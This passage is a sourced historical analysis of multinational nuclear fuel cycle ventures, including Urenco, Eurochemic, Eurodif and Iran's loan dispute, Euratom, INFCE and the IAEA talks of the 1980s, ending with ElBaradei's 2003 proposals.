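At the end of 2025 Urenco could perform 17.2 million SWU a year. At 6.9 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for about 2,500 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. The capacities of three of the plants below come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) and *Urenco USA is halfway through its planned expansion* (2026). The figure for Capenhurst, in north-west England, is the total minus those three.

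| Plant | Capacity, million SWU a year | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | 5.1 | About 6.6 by 2030 |
| Gronau, Germany | 3.4 | 3.7 in 2026–2027 |
| Capenhurst, United Kingdom | About 4 | A line for more highly enriched LEU from 2031 |
| Eunice, United States | 4.65 | 7.1 by 2036 |

The new line at Capenhurst will produce up to 27 tonnes of uranium a year for advanced reactors, enriched to as much as 19.75 per cent, just below the threshold for highly enriched uranium.

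Urenco had nearly 30 per cent of the world enrichment market in 2012, according to Hibbs and Rengifo. Its capacity, then 16.9 million SWU, has scarcely grown since, while China has added a great deal of capacity, so Urenco's share of the world total is probably somewhat smaller today. Demand is rising again, partly because Western utilities are turning away from Russian supply. Urenco's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026) value its orders at €27.3 billion, 28 per cent more than six months earlier.

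The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, share the rest. For years most of the owners wanted to sell. The British government listed its stake among assets to sell in 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *UK decides on Urenco sale*, and the utilities lost what interest they still had in the company after Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. The Netherlands at first refused, on security grounds. In May 2013 it agreed to sell because the other owners were leaving, as the Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013) explains, but only if the sale protected non-proliferation, nuclear safety and security of supply.

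Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale would be safe because the governments, not the shareholders, guard the technology, and any one government could stop a new plant abroad. The Dutch were less sure, and wanted the three governments to be able to dismiss directors, approve enrichment contracts and strip a shareholder of its votes. Their request for these powers suggests that the treaty protects the technology better than it controls the company's managers. Interested buyers and representatives of the other owners warned that such conditions would deter purchasers, and no sale followed.

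In November 2026 German newspapers reported that the German government planned to pay about €4 billion for the utilities' third of Urenco. According to Stenlund, it acted at Britain's request to keep the company in European hands after the United States had shown interest in a stake. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) notes that the government and both utilities declined to comment. If the purchase goes through, states will own all of Urenco.

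### Did the partners restrain one another?

Supporters of shared plants usually point to Urenco. The 2005 IAEA expert group said Urenco's pairing of industrial managers with a governmental committee showed that "the multinational concept can be made to work successfully". The group also said that close oversight of technology and staff, and the division of expertise among countries, lowered the risk of proliferation.

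Partners did little to watch one another in the 1970s. The warnings about Khan came from a Dutch colleague, and Dutch officials decided what to do about him, although Britain and Germany also had secrets at stake. Cooperation made the loss worse because it brought German designs to Almelo, where Khan could copy them along with the Dutch ones. Urenco was also less multinational in those years than its name suggests. The present company dates from a 1993 merger of Dutch, British and German firms, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026). Until then, each country's firm largely ran the plants in that country.

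The partners have been much better at restraining one another's governments than at stopping spies, because a government's proposals have to go before a committee where they can be vetoed. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete fuel cycle. Brazil wanted centrifuges, but West Germany could not supply them without British and Dutch consent, so Brazil received a different German enrichment process that never became commercially useful. A contract for Urenco to supply Brazil with fuel then met strong opposition in the Dutch parliament, which wanted firmer control over the plutonium that the fuel would produce. The contract eventually went ahead, but only after a public argument that a purely German supplier would not have faced.

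The Brazilian deal also shows how little the members renounced. West Germany was free to export an enrichment process because the Treaty of Almelo covered only centrifuges. No member runs a purely national centrifuge business, as supporters point out, but each has a large plant on its own soil, and before the treaty only Britain had one. Making the HEU for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU by a common estimate, and the Gronau plant could in principle do that much work several hundred times a year. To use it this way, Germany would have to expel the inspectors, break the NPT and lose its partners' cooperation. These are serious deterrents, but the NPT and safeguards would apply to a national plant too. Joint ownership adds the prospect of an immediate quarrel with Britain and the Netherlands, and dependence on a shared company for new machines.

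Neither Germany nor the Netherlands has tried to build a bomb since 1970. But both were NATO members under American protection and might well have refrained even if each had owned its own plants, so their restraint is weak evidence for the Urenco model. The critics accurately describe Urenco as a business among allies. The owners trusted one another enough to leave the plants on national territory and still agree unanimously on exports. A common commercial interest kept them together through the Khan affair and the failed sale.

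In the treaty's preamble, the members declare that they are ready to consider working with "European or other countries" interested in centrifuge enrichment, but in more than half a century they have not admitted a fourth equal owner. France received half of the technology company and the United States received a plant, and both were nuclear-armed allies.

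## Eurochemic and Eurodif: shared European plants for reprocessing and enrichment

Urenco gave all three of its member countries access to centrifuge technology. Eurochemic, which reprocessed used fuel in Belgium from 1966 to 1974, also taught its process to specialists from every member country. But Eurodif, which enriched uranium in France, let its foreign partners invest and buy enriched uranium without letting them learn how the most sensitive equipment worked. Iran, one of those partners, never received any uranium and still cites the experience as a reason to enrich at home.

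### Eurochemic at Mol

In the late 1950s only two plants in Europe reprocessed used fuel, Windscale in Britain and Marcoule in France, according to Belgoprocess' *Eurochemic*, a history by the Belgian company that later took over the site. Other countries expected to need the technology, and in December 1957 they agreed to develop it together in the first joint undertaking of the European Nuclear Energy Agency. The members were West Germany, France, Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark, Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Portugal, Turkey and Spain, but not Britain.

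Governments and private partners, mainly electricity producers, paid for the plant. Its budget rose from $21.4 million to $35.75 million. Belgium, France and West Germany together held more than half of the shares. Eurochemic divided the construction work among contractors from the member countries so that each could gain experience in building such a plant. It also had a research laboratory, where staff practised on a test version of the main separation column. When the plant opened in July 1966, it employed 378 people of thirteen nationalities.

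By 1974 Eurochemic had reprocessed 181.5 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium fuel, about half of it from commercial reactors, and 30.6 tonnes of fuel containing HEU. The plant could handle at most 60 tonnes a year, so the total was about three and a half years' work at full capacity. Reactors in the member countries used fuel of different lengths and alloys, which complicated the work.

The Eurochemic plant separated 677 kg of plutonium, enough for more than eighty bombs by the IAEA's rough figure of 8 kg each. Joint ownership of a reprocessing plant does little to prevent proliferation if each member can take its plutonium home and use it as it likes under ordinary safeguards, as Scheinman argued in *Multinational Alternatives and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1981).

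### Why Eurochemic closed

Soon after the plant opened, its two largest prospective customers, France and West Germany, decided to develop industrial reprocessing on their own. Eurochemic was too small to compete with the plants they had in mind. Scheinman's essay explains why a shared plant had little to offer them. Reprocessing made up only a few per cent of the cost of nuclear power, so a bigger plant would not save much. Countries that planned to run breeder reactors, which are designed to make more fissile material than they consume, would need national plants as large as any shared one, and could run them without needing a dozen partners to agree on everything.

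In the early 1970s France and West Germany joined Britain in United Reprocessors, a group that coordinated national plants and exchanged technical information but owned no plants. One of its first acts was to persuade West Germany to postpone a commercial reprocessing plant, because the three countries expected too much capacity. By the time West Germany returned to the project, at Gorleben, anti-nuclear and environmental groups strongly opposed it.

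Eurochemic stopped reprocessing in 1974. The Dutch government left the company in 1975 and the Turkish government in 1980, according to the company's activity report for 1981, held by the Laka Foundation. More than 190 employees maintained the idle plant for a decade in case it reopened. Belgium had planned to use the plant for Belgian fuel alone, but soon after taking it over in 1984 decided to close it for good. The former partners helped pay for dismantling it.

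Scheinman rejected the view that the closure proved multinational plants unworkable. He regarded Eurochemic as a training centre that had served its purpose by helping its members establish a new industry. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996) describes a larger ambition for the company, to become the nucleus of a European reprocessing industry. The agency's predecessor had set up the company, so its account of the original aim deserves some weight, and Scheinman allowed that smaller members may have hoped for a single European company.

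The two aims also conflicted. Eurochemic trained people who could then work for its competitors, and its rules did not prevent members from building their own plants. Many former employees later took senior posts in nuclear companies and international organizations. The training probably mattered less to France, which already had Marcoule, than to West Germany.

For the same reason, Scheinman thought Eurochemic was a poor model for limiting the spread of reprocessing. But Eurochemic did not lead to a new nuclear-armed state. France, the only former member with nuclear weapons, tested its first bomb in February 1960, before construction began at the Belgian site.

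### Eurodif and the French monopoly on know-how

France founded Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden sold its 10 per cent share to Iran the following year, as Nephew and Clawson note in an analysis for the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The company built a gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin in southern France. In this process, pumps force a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 pass through a little more easily.

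Only France knew how to make the barriers. It shared less sensitive technology with its partners and divided orders for ordinary equipment among their industries. Each partner was entitled to a share of the output proportional to its investment. By the mid-2000s Eurodif was performing about 8 million SWU of enrichment a year and supplying almost 100 reactors worldwide, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

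This design reduced the risk of proliferation because a partner that never saw the barriers could not copy them, and France, which already had nuclear weapons, had no need to seize the plant to make a bomb. The IAEA expert group of 2005 considered Eurodif a successful multinational venture because enriching in only one country limited the risks of diversion, breakout and the spread of technology. The partners had not, however, promised to forgo enrichment of their own. Eurodif kept French technology from Iran, but Iran later bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network.

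Secrecy also affected how much say the partners had in the business. *Arms Control Today* suggests that they could not easily make informed decisions about matters such as investing in new technology, but Scheinman, writing when the plant was new, thought that they had the information they needed. Figures on costs and output may well have been enough to supervise an existing plant, but the partners had to rely largely on French advice to judge whether diffusion would remain competitive.

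Unlike Urenco, Eurodif operated solely under French law. No treaty gave the other governments a veto over its decisions, and France's influence grew when the market weakened. Italy built fewer reactors than planned but still had to take and pay for its share of the uranium, which left it with more fuel than it wanted. In 1980 the French state company Cogema agreed in principle to buy part of the Italian stake, which would raise its own holding to 51 per cent. Iran, another partner, complained that it got less fuel than it wanted.

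### Iran's loan and the dispute with France

Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a company it owned jointly with France. Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a 1977 American survey of the shareholdings, in which Sofidif owned 25 per cent of Eurodif and Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, giving Iran an indirect 10 per cent of Eurodif. France held 28 per cent directly, Italy 25, and Belgium and Spain 11 each. Iran also took 20 per cent of Coredif, a consortium formed in 1975 to study whether to build a second plant.

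The shah's government lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to help build the plant at Tricastin. In return, Iran could buy 10 per cent of the output. At the plant's later rate of production, that share would have been enough each year for about 116 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment.

The Eurodif plant began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's Islamic Revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first, and his government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then asked for the loan back with interest. France replied that Iran owed more than the $180 million it had already paid, because the shah had ordered enrichment that the new government no longer wanted. In *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*, French companies sought compensation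 and asked the courts to attach the loan repayments due to Iran, which would have kept the money available to meet their claims.

The quarrel widened to include the French hostages held by pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* reported in November 1986 that French officials had repeatedly said they hoped Iran would help to free the hostages once the two governments had settled the loan. Under an agreement reached that autumn, France repaid $330 million. In May 1987 the Iranian parliament voted to send the dispute to international arbitration, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987).

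The two sides settled at the end of 1991. According to *Arms Control Today*, Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, while French firms received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer. If that sum includes the $330 million payment, Iran earned about 3 per cent a year on its money, well below inflation over the period.

By then Iran wanted the uranium after all and asked for delivery under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran remained a shareholder, but the settlement left its shares with little practical value. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif's only activities were sitting on Eurodif's supervisory board and passing dividends to its shareholders. In 2007 France blocked Iran's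 dividends too, because the UN Security Council had ordered a freeze on the funds of Iran's atomic energy organization.

### Eurodif as an argument for enriching at home

Iranian officials have often told this story. In a statement that the IAEA circulated in 2005, Iran recalled its 10 per cent share and its billion dollars, and complained that it had not received "even a gram of uranium". Javad Zarif, then Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, wrote more generally that other countries had obstructed Iran's rights as a shareholder in nuclear companies, and concluded in *An Unnecessary Crisis* (2005) that relying only on foreign fuel would leave Iran's power stations at the mercy of suppliers' "political whims". Soltanieh, a former Iranian ambassador to the IAEA, listed Eurodif among the reasons why Iran had "no option" but to enrich uranium itself. The episode has also influenced Iran's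 response to later offers of enrichment abroad.

Iran received no uranium, but its officials usually omit that their own government cancelled the contract. The Stimson Center's *Broken Past Broken Promises Make No Uranium Enrichment a Deal Breaker* repeats much of the Iranian version when it says that the Europeans "reneged" after the revolution, which is misleading for 1979. *Arms Control Today* describes an Iranian cancellation, and the published summary of the French court case also refers to Iran's repudiation of the agreements.

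The practical harm to Iran was smaller than Tehran suggests. Iran had no working power reactor in 1991, because its German supplier had left the Bushehr reactor unfinished. The 2005 statement said that Iran had desperately needed the uranium for a research reactor that made medical isotopes. But Eurodif produced fuel for power stations, and the research reactor needed much more highly enriched uranium, so a delivery from Tricastin would not have helped.

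Iran has a better case about what happened after it changed its mind. France's legal argument was that the contract had expired, but by 1991 Western governments were already imposing sanctions on Iran, and a friendly shareholder could probably have negotiated a new contract. Iran's shares did not guarantee its supply once relations had broken down, because the plant was in France, under French law and management, and Iran had no treaty to invoke and did not know how to make the fuel elsewhere.

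The case therefore shows that part-ownership of a plant does not secure supply when the host state controls the plant and the partner has no enforceable claim to its output. Tehran draws a broader conclusion, but the case is much weaker evidence about plants whose partners have a treaty, a veto or a stock of fuel outside the host's reach.

### Euratom's ownership of fissile material

Euratom separates ownership from control even more sharply. Between 1955 and 1957, its founders (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) argued fiercely over whether it should both own fissile material and have a monopoly on its supply. France wanted the monopoly. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, the French delegation called this the best way to give every member equal access and to control how the material was used. France also hoped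 that Euratom would have as much influence in nuclear affairs as the United States and the Soviet Union.

Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes special fissile materials, which include plutonium and enriched uranium, "the property of the Community", meaning Euratom. This applies to whatever a member state, company or person produces or imports, provided it is subject to Euratom's safeguards. Those safeguards do not cover material set aside for defence, so Euratom does not own the plutonium in French warheads.

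Article 87 gives nearly all the benefits of ownership to whoever lawfully holds the material. Governments and companies have an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, health and safety rules, and the Euratom supply agency's option to buy material. A power company that buys enriched uranium can therefore store it and burn it in its reactor without ever holding legal title.

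The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have owned fissile material and run the enrichment plants itself. Euratom owns fissile material but does not control it by running the plants. Its inspectors can check the accounts and visit the plants, but they could do that even if the power companies owned the material. If a government seized the plutonium on its territory, it would be taking Euratom's property, but Euratom has no force of its own to stop it.

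## The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation and the talks around it, 1975 to 1987

After India's nuclear test in May 1974, planned sales of reprocessing technology to Brazil and Pakistan added to governments' worries about plutonium. The oil crisis had also led governments to plan a large number of reactors, and many expected to reprocess the spent fuel and use the plutonium as reactor fuel. Critics feared a "plutonium economy" in which bomb material would become an ordinary commodity.

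In 1976 the United States asked the other main exporters to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. They agreed only to show restraint and to urge buyers to accept multinational participation, according to Scheinman's essay for the Arms Control Association, but in practice the sales largely ended. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and proposed an international study of alternatives to plutonium fuel. The IAEA was by then finishing a study of a different approach, in which countries would continue reprocessing but do it jointly.

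### Regional fuel cycle centres

The first NPT review conference, in 1975, declared that regional or multinational centres might be a safe and economical way to serve many countries. The IAEA studied the idea from 1975 to 1977. Several countries would send their used fuel to one site, which would reprocess it and make the plutonium into new fuel under full safeguards.

By the study's estimates, which appear in extracts the IAEA reprinted in 2005, 15 countries outside the communist bloc might have needed reprocessing in 1976, and 46 might need it by 1990. Twenty-one of the 46 would discharge less than 50 tonnes of fuel a year, too little to keep even the small Eurochemic plant busy. A large shared plant would cost each of them much less than a national one, and a country with a cheap and reliable service would have less reason to build its own plant. The agreement setting up the centre could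 also limit what its members did at home. Discouraging national plants would still not be enough, according to the study, because a government could build a small one from published information.

Interested governments were to begin with informal talks at the IAEA, and preferably build no competing plants during the talks. They would then form a "study syndicate" and make tentative commitments on the site, their investment and how much they would use the centre. A treaty would follow. Alternatively, a country could open an existing national plant to partners.

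No group of governments set up such a centre. The IAEA judged the idea technically sound but foresaw problems with technology transfer among partners, plutonium security and obstruction by the host state. Nobody had to solve these problems, because the study described a centre with no site or members. Large nuclear countries had little to gain from sharing, as France and West Germany had shown by abandoning Eurochemic, and small ones could store their spent fuel or pay someone else to reprocess it. American support would also have been hard to win after April 1977, since every centre would have separated plutonium.

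### How the Evaluation worked

Carter's study became the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE). He wanted it to develop alternative fuel cycles and ways to assure fuel supplies and used-fuel storage for countries that shared American non-proliferation aims. The leaders of the main Western economies accepted the proposal "in principle" at their London summit in May 1977, according to the European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980), a report to the Community's member governments.

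Forty countries met in Washington that October to organize the work. According to the IAEA engineer Skjoldebrand in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, they agreed that it would be a technical and analytical study, "not a negotiation", and that its results would commit nobody. The founding communiqué also promised to respect each country's fuel cycle policy. These terms made it easy to take part, and 66 countries had done so by the end, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, none of which had joined the NPT. But under the same terms, the participants could hardly use the study to tell France or Japan to stop reprocessing.

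Countries volunteered to chair the eight working groups.

| Group | Subject | Chaired jointly by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply of uranium and heavy water | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2 | Supply of enrichment | France, West Germany, Iran |
| 3 | Long-term assurances of fuel, technology and services | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| 4 | Reprocessing and the handling and reuse of plutonium | Japan, United Kingdom |
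| 5 | Fast breeder reactors | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| 6 | Management of used fuel | Argentina, Spain |
| 7 | Waste management and disposal | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8 | Advanced fuel cycles and reactors | South Korea, Romania, United States |

Two countries with their own reprocessing programmes thus led the work on reprocessing. The United States helped lead only one group, on the new fuel cycles it hoped would replace plutonium, but an American, Abram Chayes, chaired the committee that coordinated all eight groups.

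Skjoldebrand counted 134 meetings of the groups between 1977 and 1979. The IAEA reproduced some 25,000 pages for them and for the final conference. *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (*Energy Policy*, 1980) gives 61 meetings and 519 experts from 46 countries, perhaps because it leaves out subgroups. The final conference, in Vienna in February 1980, received the reports without separate or dissenting views, but noted in its communiqué that this did not mean every member agreed with every word.

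### Was any fuel cycle proof against proliferation?

The participants concluded that no fuel cycle was safer than the others in all circumstances. They thought the risk depended on the country, its plants and the controls on them, all of which could change.

The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) set back the American hope of a technical remedy for proliferation. Its experts examined ways to make plutonium harder to misuse. In co-processing, for example, a plant never fully separates plutonium from uranium. In spiking, it adds radioactive material to make the fuel dangerous to handle. According to *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980), a memorandum for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the experts found that such measures could do a lot to prevent theft but little to prevent proliferation. A thief might be unable to purify the material, but a government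 with a reprocessing plant could do so fairly easily. The experts put more faith in safeguards, and potentially in institutions such as multinational plants.

The group on breeder reactors maintained that breeders posed no greater risk of diversion than ordinary reactors that reused plutonium and, in the long term, no greater risk than the once-through cycle, in which the operator stores used fuel without reprocessing it. The long-term comparison has some basis, because the radiation that makes used fuel dangerous to handle fades over the decades. This reasoning applies much less to the near term, when only a country that reprocesses has separated plutonium at hand.

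Two other technical findings tended to be reassuring. The first was that plutonium from power reactors was an unattractive route to a bomb compared with plutonium made for the purpose. Hanrahan pointed out that the American government had declared reactor plutonium usable in weapons and that no other nuclear power had disputed this. The second was that converting an enrichment plant from LEU to HEU would be extremely difficult. This was fair for the huge diffusion plants but not for centrifuge plants.

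### What enrichment and reprocessing would cost

The experts expected existing enrichment plants and those under construction to meet demand until 1990, and planned plants to meet it until after 1995. Few countries had the money and industry to build a commercial plant. The enrichment group thought that limiting the number of plants, and adding capacity only when the market needed it, would help non-proliferation. It also noted that multinational plants would be more complicated to manage. Buyers therefore had little commercial reason to found another company like Urenco.

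The economic case for reprocessing depended on the price of uranium and on what the owner did with the plutonium. Reusing the plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money. Breeder reactors could make reprocessing much more worthwhile, but only if they became cheaper to build and fuel. Some governments were willing to pay extra anyway, because plutonium recovered at home would reduce their dependence on foreign uranium.

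The experts' concern about uranium came from the demand forecasts. Hanrahan gives a forecast of 117,000 to 208,000 short tons of uranium oxide for 2000. The experts thought mines might produce 143,000 to 156,000 short tons a year at their peak in the 1990s, in the best conditions. If demand reached the upper end of the forecast, the world would run short of uranium and breeders would be very valuable.

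### The forecast and what was built

INFCE's forecasts of nuclear capacity relied heavily on national estimates, which came from governments with nuclear programmes to promote. The table compares INFCE's forecasts with the US Department of Energy's lower estimates of July 1979 and with the capacity later in operation, all in gigawatts (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor). The forecasts left out the communist countries, so the last column gives the world totals in the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007) minus Eastern Europe, though it still includes China's few reactors.

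| Year | INFCE forecast | US Department of Energy forecast | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 245–274 | 216–247 | 215 |
| 1990 | 373–462 | 305–376 | 276 |
| 1995 | 550–770 | 418–552 | 298 |
| 2000 | 850–1,200 | 550–750 | 305 |

The lowest INFCE forecast for 2000 was nearly three times the actual capacity that year, and the highest was almost four times. Even the more cautious American forecast was far too high. Expansion slowed sharply after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The number of reactors under construction in North America fell from 94 in 1980 to 38 in 1985, but the number in operation rose by only 27, so utilities must have abandoned many unfinished reactors.

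The case for regional centres had rested on similar expectations. Forecasts had suggested that 46 non-communist countries might need reprocessing by 1990, but in 2007 only 30 countries in the whole world had working nuclear power plants. With so much less used fuel, the existing reprocessors could meet the demand. Uranium was also less scarce than forecast, so there was much less reason to hurry with breeders. The slowdown in nuclear power probably did more than any agreement to limit the spread of reprocessing, and it left governments with little reason to negotiate over shared plants.

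### Institutional remedies

INFCE's experts favoured a gradual move towards multinational ventures, which might in time lead to regional centres. But the reprocessing group expected countries to start as customers of the large national plants and build their own as their programmes grew, which would have spread the technology. The same group saw little demand for an International Nuclear Fuel Authority, a proposed world body that would provide fuel services.

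The groups on breeders and used fuel were also cautious. The breeder group recognized that a multinational plant would be easier to safeguard, but weighed this against the risk of passing technology to the plant's partners. The used fuel group considered national storage sites the realistic choice in the near future because it was unclear which countries would host an international store. The participants left membership, voting, finance and the host state's powers to governments because these were political matters outside INFCE's terms of reference.

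The group on supply proposed two kinds of insurance. In an emergency network, electricity companies or governments would commit part of their fuel stocks to a common pool. An international fuel bank would hold natural uranium and LEU, or claims to them, and supply a customer whose contract had failed for reasons other than a breach of its non-proliferation commitments. The group insisted that supply should start automatically once agreed conditions were met, but it did not settle what those conditions should be.

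### Two readings of the result

Washington and the governments committed to plutonium both found support in the reports. The American ambassador, Gerard Smith, told the final conference that the United States still believed it could "prudently defer" moves towards a plutonium economy. Hanrahan wrote his memorandum in March 1980 because people were telling the commissioners that the United States had agreed to the passages favourable to reprocessing. His draft reply stressed that used fuel could be stored safely, that disposal without reprocessing looked realistic, and that recycling in ordinary reactors would bring at best a small economic advantage.

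However, he relied on a separate study by the US Department of Energy for the claim that the once-through cycle was safer. INFCE's participants had declined to rank the fuel cycles in that way. The *Energy Policy* article *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* also describes INFCE's recommendations as diverging from American policy.

The European Commission, speaking for a Community that included France, West Germany and Britain, thought INFCE's results largely confirmed its position. It held that member states were right to keep open the option of using plutonium in both ordinary reactors and breeders, and therefore to reprocess. It thought the American search for radically new fuel cycles was unlikely to succeed. It also cited INFCE for the view that governments seek nuclear weapons for political reasons and that civilian nuclear power is neither the easiest nor the cheapest way to make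 them.

In Britain, a member of parliament asked whether INFCE's results had vindicated the country's stand on reprocessing. The minister, Norman Lamont, answered that the participating governments had adopted the reports and that his own would consider the findings, according to Hansard (1980). Japan had helped to lead the group on reprocessing, but in 1980 JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's forum, treated the end of INFCE as only the start of talks on an international consensus.

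The Europeans had the stronger case on policy, because INFCE gave Washington no technical grounds for demanding that other countries give up reprocessing. But the American case was stronger on cost, since recycling in ordinary reactors saved little even on INFCE's own assumptions, and the case for breeders depended on uranium demand that never materialized.

### International Plutonium Storage

Reprocessing countries were going to accumulate plutonium whatever INFCE concluded. In 1978 the IAEA's director general invited experts to work out how the agency could take custody of surplus plutonium under the deposit article of its Statute. INFCE's reprocessing group supported the idea, and the European Commission was willing to join if the scheme did not discriminate or hinder the Community's nuclear industry.

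The experts agreed on many of the practical arrangements. The IAEA would supervise designated stores at places that already held plutonium, such as reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants, and record what went in and out. Building its own stores would cost too much. Keeping the plutonium where it was would avoid dangerous transport but leave it within reach of the host state.

They could not agree on when plutonium had to be deposited or on what terms its owner could take it back. Their final report, of November 1982, set out three incompatible schemes. The summary here is based on the extracts that the IAEA reprinted.

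| Question | Alternative A | Alternative B | Alternative C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which plutonium would the IAEA register? | All separated plutonium under safeguards | Only what the owner declares to be surplus | All separated plutonium for peaceful purposes, under safeguards or not |
| What counts as surplus? | Whatever has no stated use | Whatever the owner decides it does not need | Whatever has no stated use |
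| When would the owner get it back? | Once the IAEA is satisfied that the use is peaceful, under safeguards and will not create a stockpile | On request, with details of the amount, timing and destination | Once the IAEA has assessed the stated use in advance and confirmed that it is also non-explosive |
| What would the IAEA check afterwards? | That the owner uses the plutonium as stated | Nothing beyond ordinary safeguards | That the owner uses it as stated, with a review of leftover material |

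The dispute over release was about who would judge a country's needs. Under alternative B the owner would decide what plutonium to deposit and when to withdraw it, and the IAEA would do little more than store it. The owner would also set the limits on working stocks at its fuel plants. A government could build up plutonium for years by declaring a need for it. Under alternative C the IAEA could hold up a withdrawal by refusing to accept the owner's explanation, and an advisory body of participating countries would consider disputes. That would make a stockpile much harder to build, but a country that relied on plutonium fuel would have to trust other governments not to block withdrawals for political reasons.

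Alternative C's ban on explosive use also mattered. India had called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion, so a rule requiring only "peaceful" use might have allowed a government to withdraw plutonium for another such test.

The experts had also agreed that any scheme should encourage the use of plutonium fuel, serve non-proliferation, treat states equally and not interfere with national energy programmes. These aims would have been hard to meet together, since a check on plutonium strong enough to prevent stockpiling would interfere with some national programme. The experts sent the report to the director general without choosing among the three schemes, and no store was set up. A parallel group on storing used fuel also failed to reach consensus.

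### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

Countries that bought fuel complained instead about the conditions exporters attached to it. Many supply agreements gave the exporter a right of prior consent, which meant that the customer needed the exporter's permission to reprocess the fuel or pass it to a third country. In the late 1970s some exporters tightened their conditions, applied them to existing contracts and held up deliveries until customers agreed. INFCE's supply group found that interruptions had been few and had caused delay and expense without harming power production. But pressure meant to discourage national plants could lead countries to build them. The group on used fuel reported that some countries had already moved towards self-sufficiency earlier than their economies required because they doubted their suppliers.

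The supply group suggested that exporters settle the criteria for consent before signing long-term contracts. It also suggested that if an exporter later wanted stricter terms, deliveries might continue during negotiations, at least until the talks had clearly failed. In June 1980 the IAEA's board created the Committee on Assurances of Supply to turn such ideas into principles that governments would accept.

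By May 1985, after sixteen sessions, the committee had a draft, though some delegations still had reservations about parts of it. The IAEA also reprinted it. Two of the draft's provisions show how far apart exporters and customers were.

Under the first, parties would change an agreement only by mutual consent, through a procedure settled beforehand, and would apply prior consent clauses "in an established and predictable manner". This would have ruled out imposing new conditions on old contracts, as the American Congress had done in 1978. An exporter that became alarmed about a customer's intentions would have needed the customer's agreement to tighten the terms. But the customer would still have lacked protection where the original agreement gave the exporter a veto without saying how it would be used.

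The second concerned what a country had to promise in return for reliable supply. Under the draft, each state would make an internationally binding commitment with IAEA safeguards, but could decide how to make it. Many had done so by joining the NPT or the Latin American treaty against nuclear weapons, while others, according to the draft, had issued declarations of national policy. An exporter that accepted this would have given up a strong means of pressing countries to join the NPT, but countries outside the treaty would not accept membership as a condition of supply. The delegates could not agree on a single meaning of "non-proliferation", so the introduction recorded a shared objective and added that treaty members understood the term according to their treaties.

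The committee's work ended in 1987 without agreement. According to the IAEA's record, a delegate to its General Conference that year complained that the committee had not succeeded after more than five years, and that the more developing countries fulfilled their treaty obligations, the less they benefited from nuclear energy. A United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, held in 1987 after seven years of preparation, also reached no specific conclusions.

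Scheinman, writing for the Arms Control Association, judged that the exporters' own group was the only institutional effort to take root after India's nuclear test. The group did not need the consent of its customers, many of whom resented it as a cartel. The idea of multinational plants received little high-level attention until ElBaradei revived it in 2003, when the main worry had shifted from plutonium to centrifuges.

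## The proposals of 2003 to 2011 for multinational fuel cycle centres

ElBaradei set out his plan in *The Economist* in October 2003. He wanted to put all enrichment and reprocessing plants under multinational control, and to include the nuclear powers and countries outside the NPT. A dissident group had revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear work the year before, and North Korea had announced that it was leaving the treaty. Within months the exposure of Khan's network showed that a government could also buy centrifuge technology from private dealers.

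Governments also expected nuclear power to grow again after two decades of near standstill. In *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Yudin (2009) cites an IAEA projection that world capacity would rise from 372 gigawatts in 2008 to between 473 and 748 in 2030. About 25 countries without nuclear power were considering it or had decided to build reactors, and some might want to make their own fuel. The case for shared plants depended less on such forecasts than it had in the 1970s, because a single centrifuge plant could be dangerous however few reactors it served; Iran, for example, began enriching uranium before it had a working power reactor.

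### The expert group of 2004 and 2005

In June 2004 ElBaradei appointed experts from 26 countries under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department. ElBaradei asked them to identify options for sharing the fuel cycle, weigh the incentives for and against each, and review past attempts. He also told them that new approaches had to go beyond denying countries technology. They met for four weeks in all and reported in February 2005. They did not claim to agree on which options were desirable or feasible.

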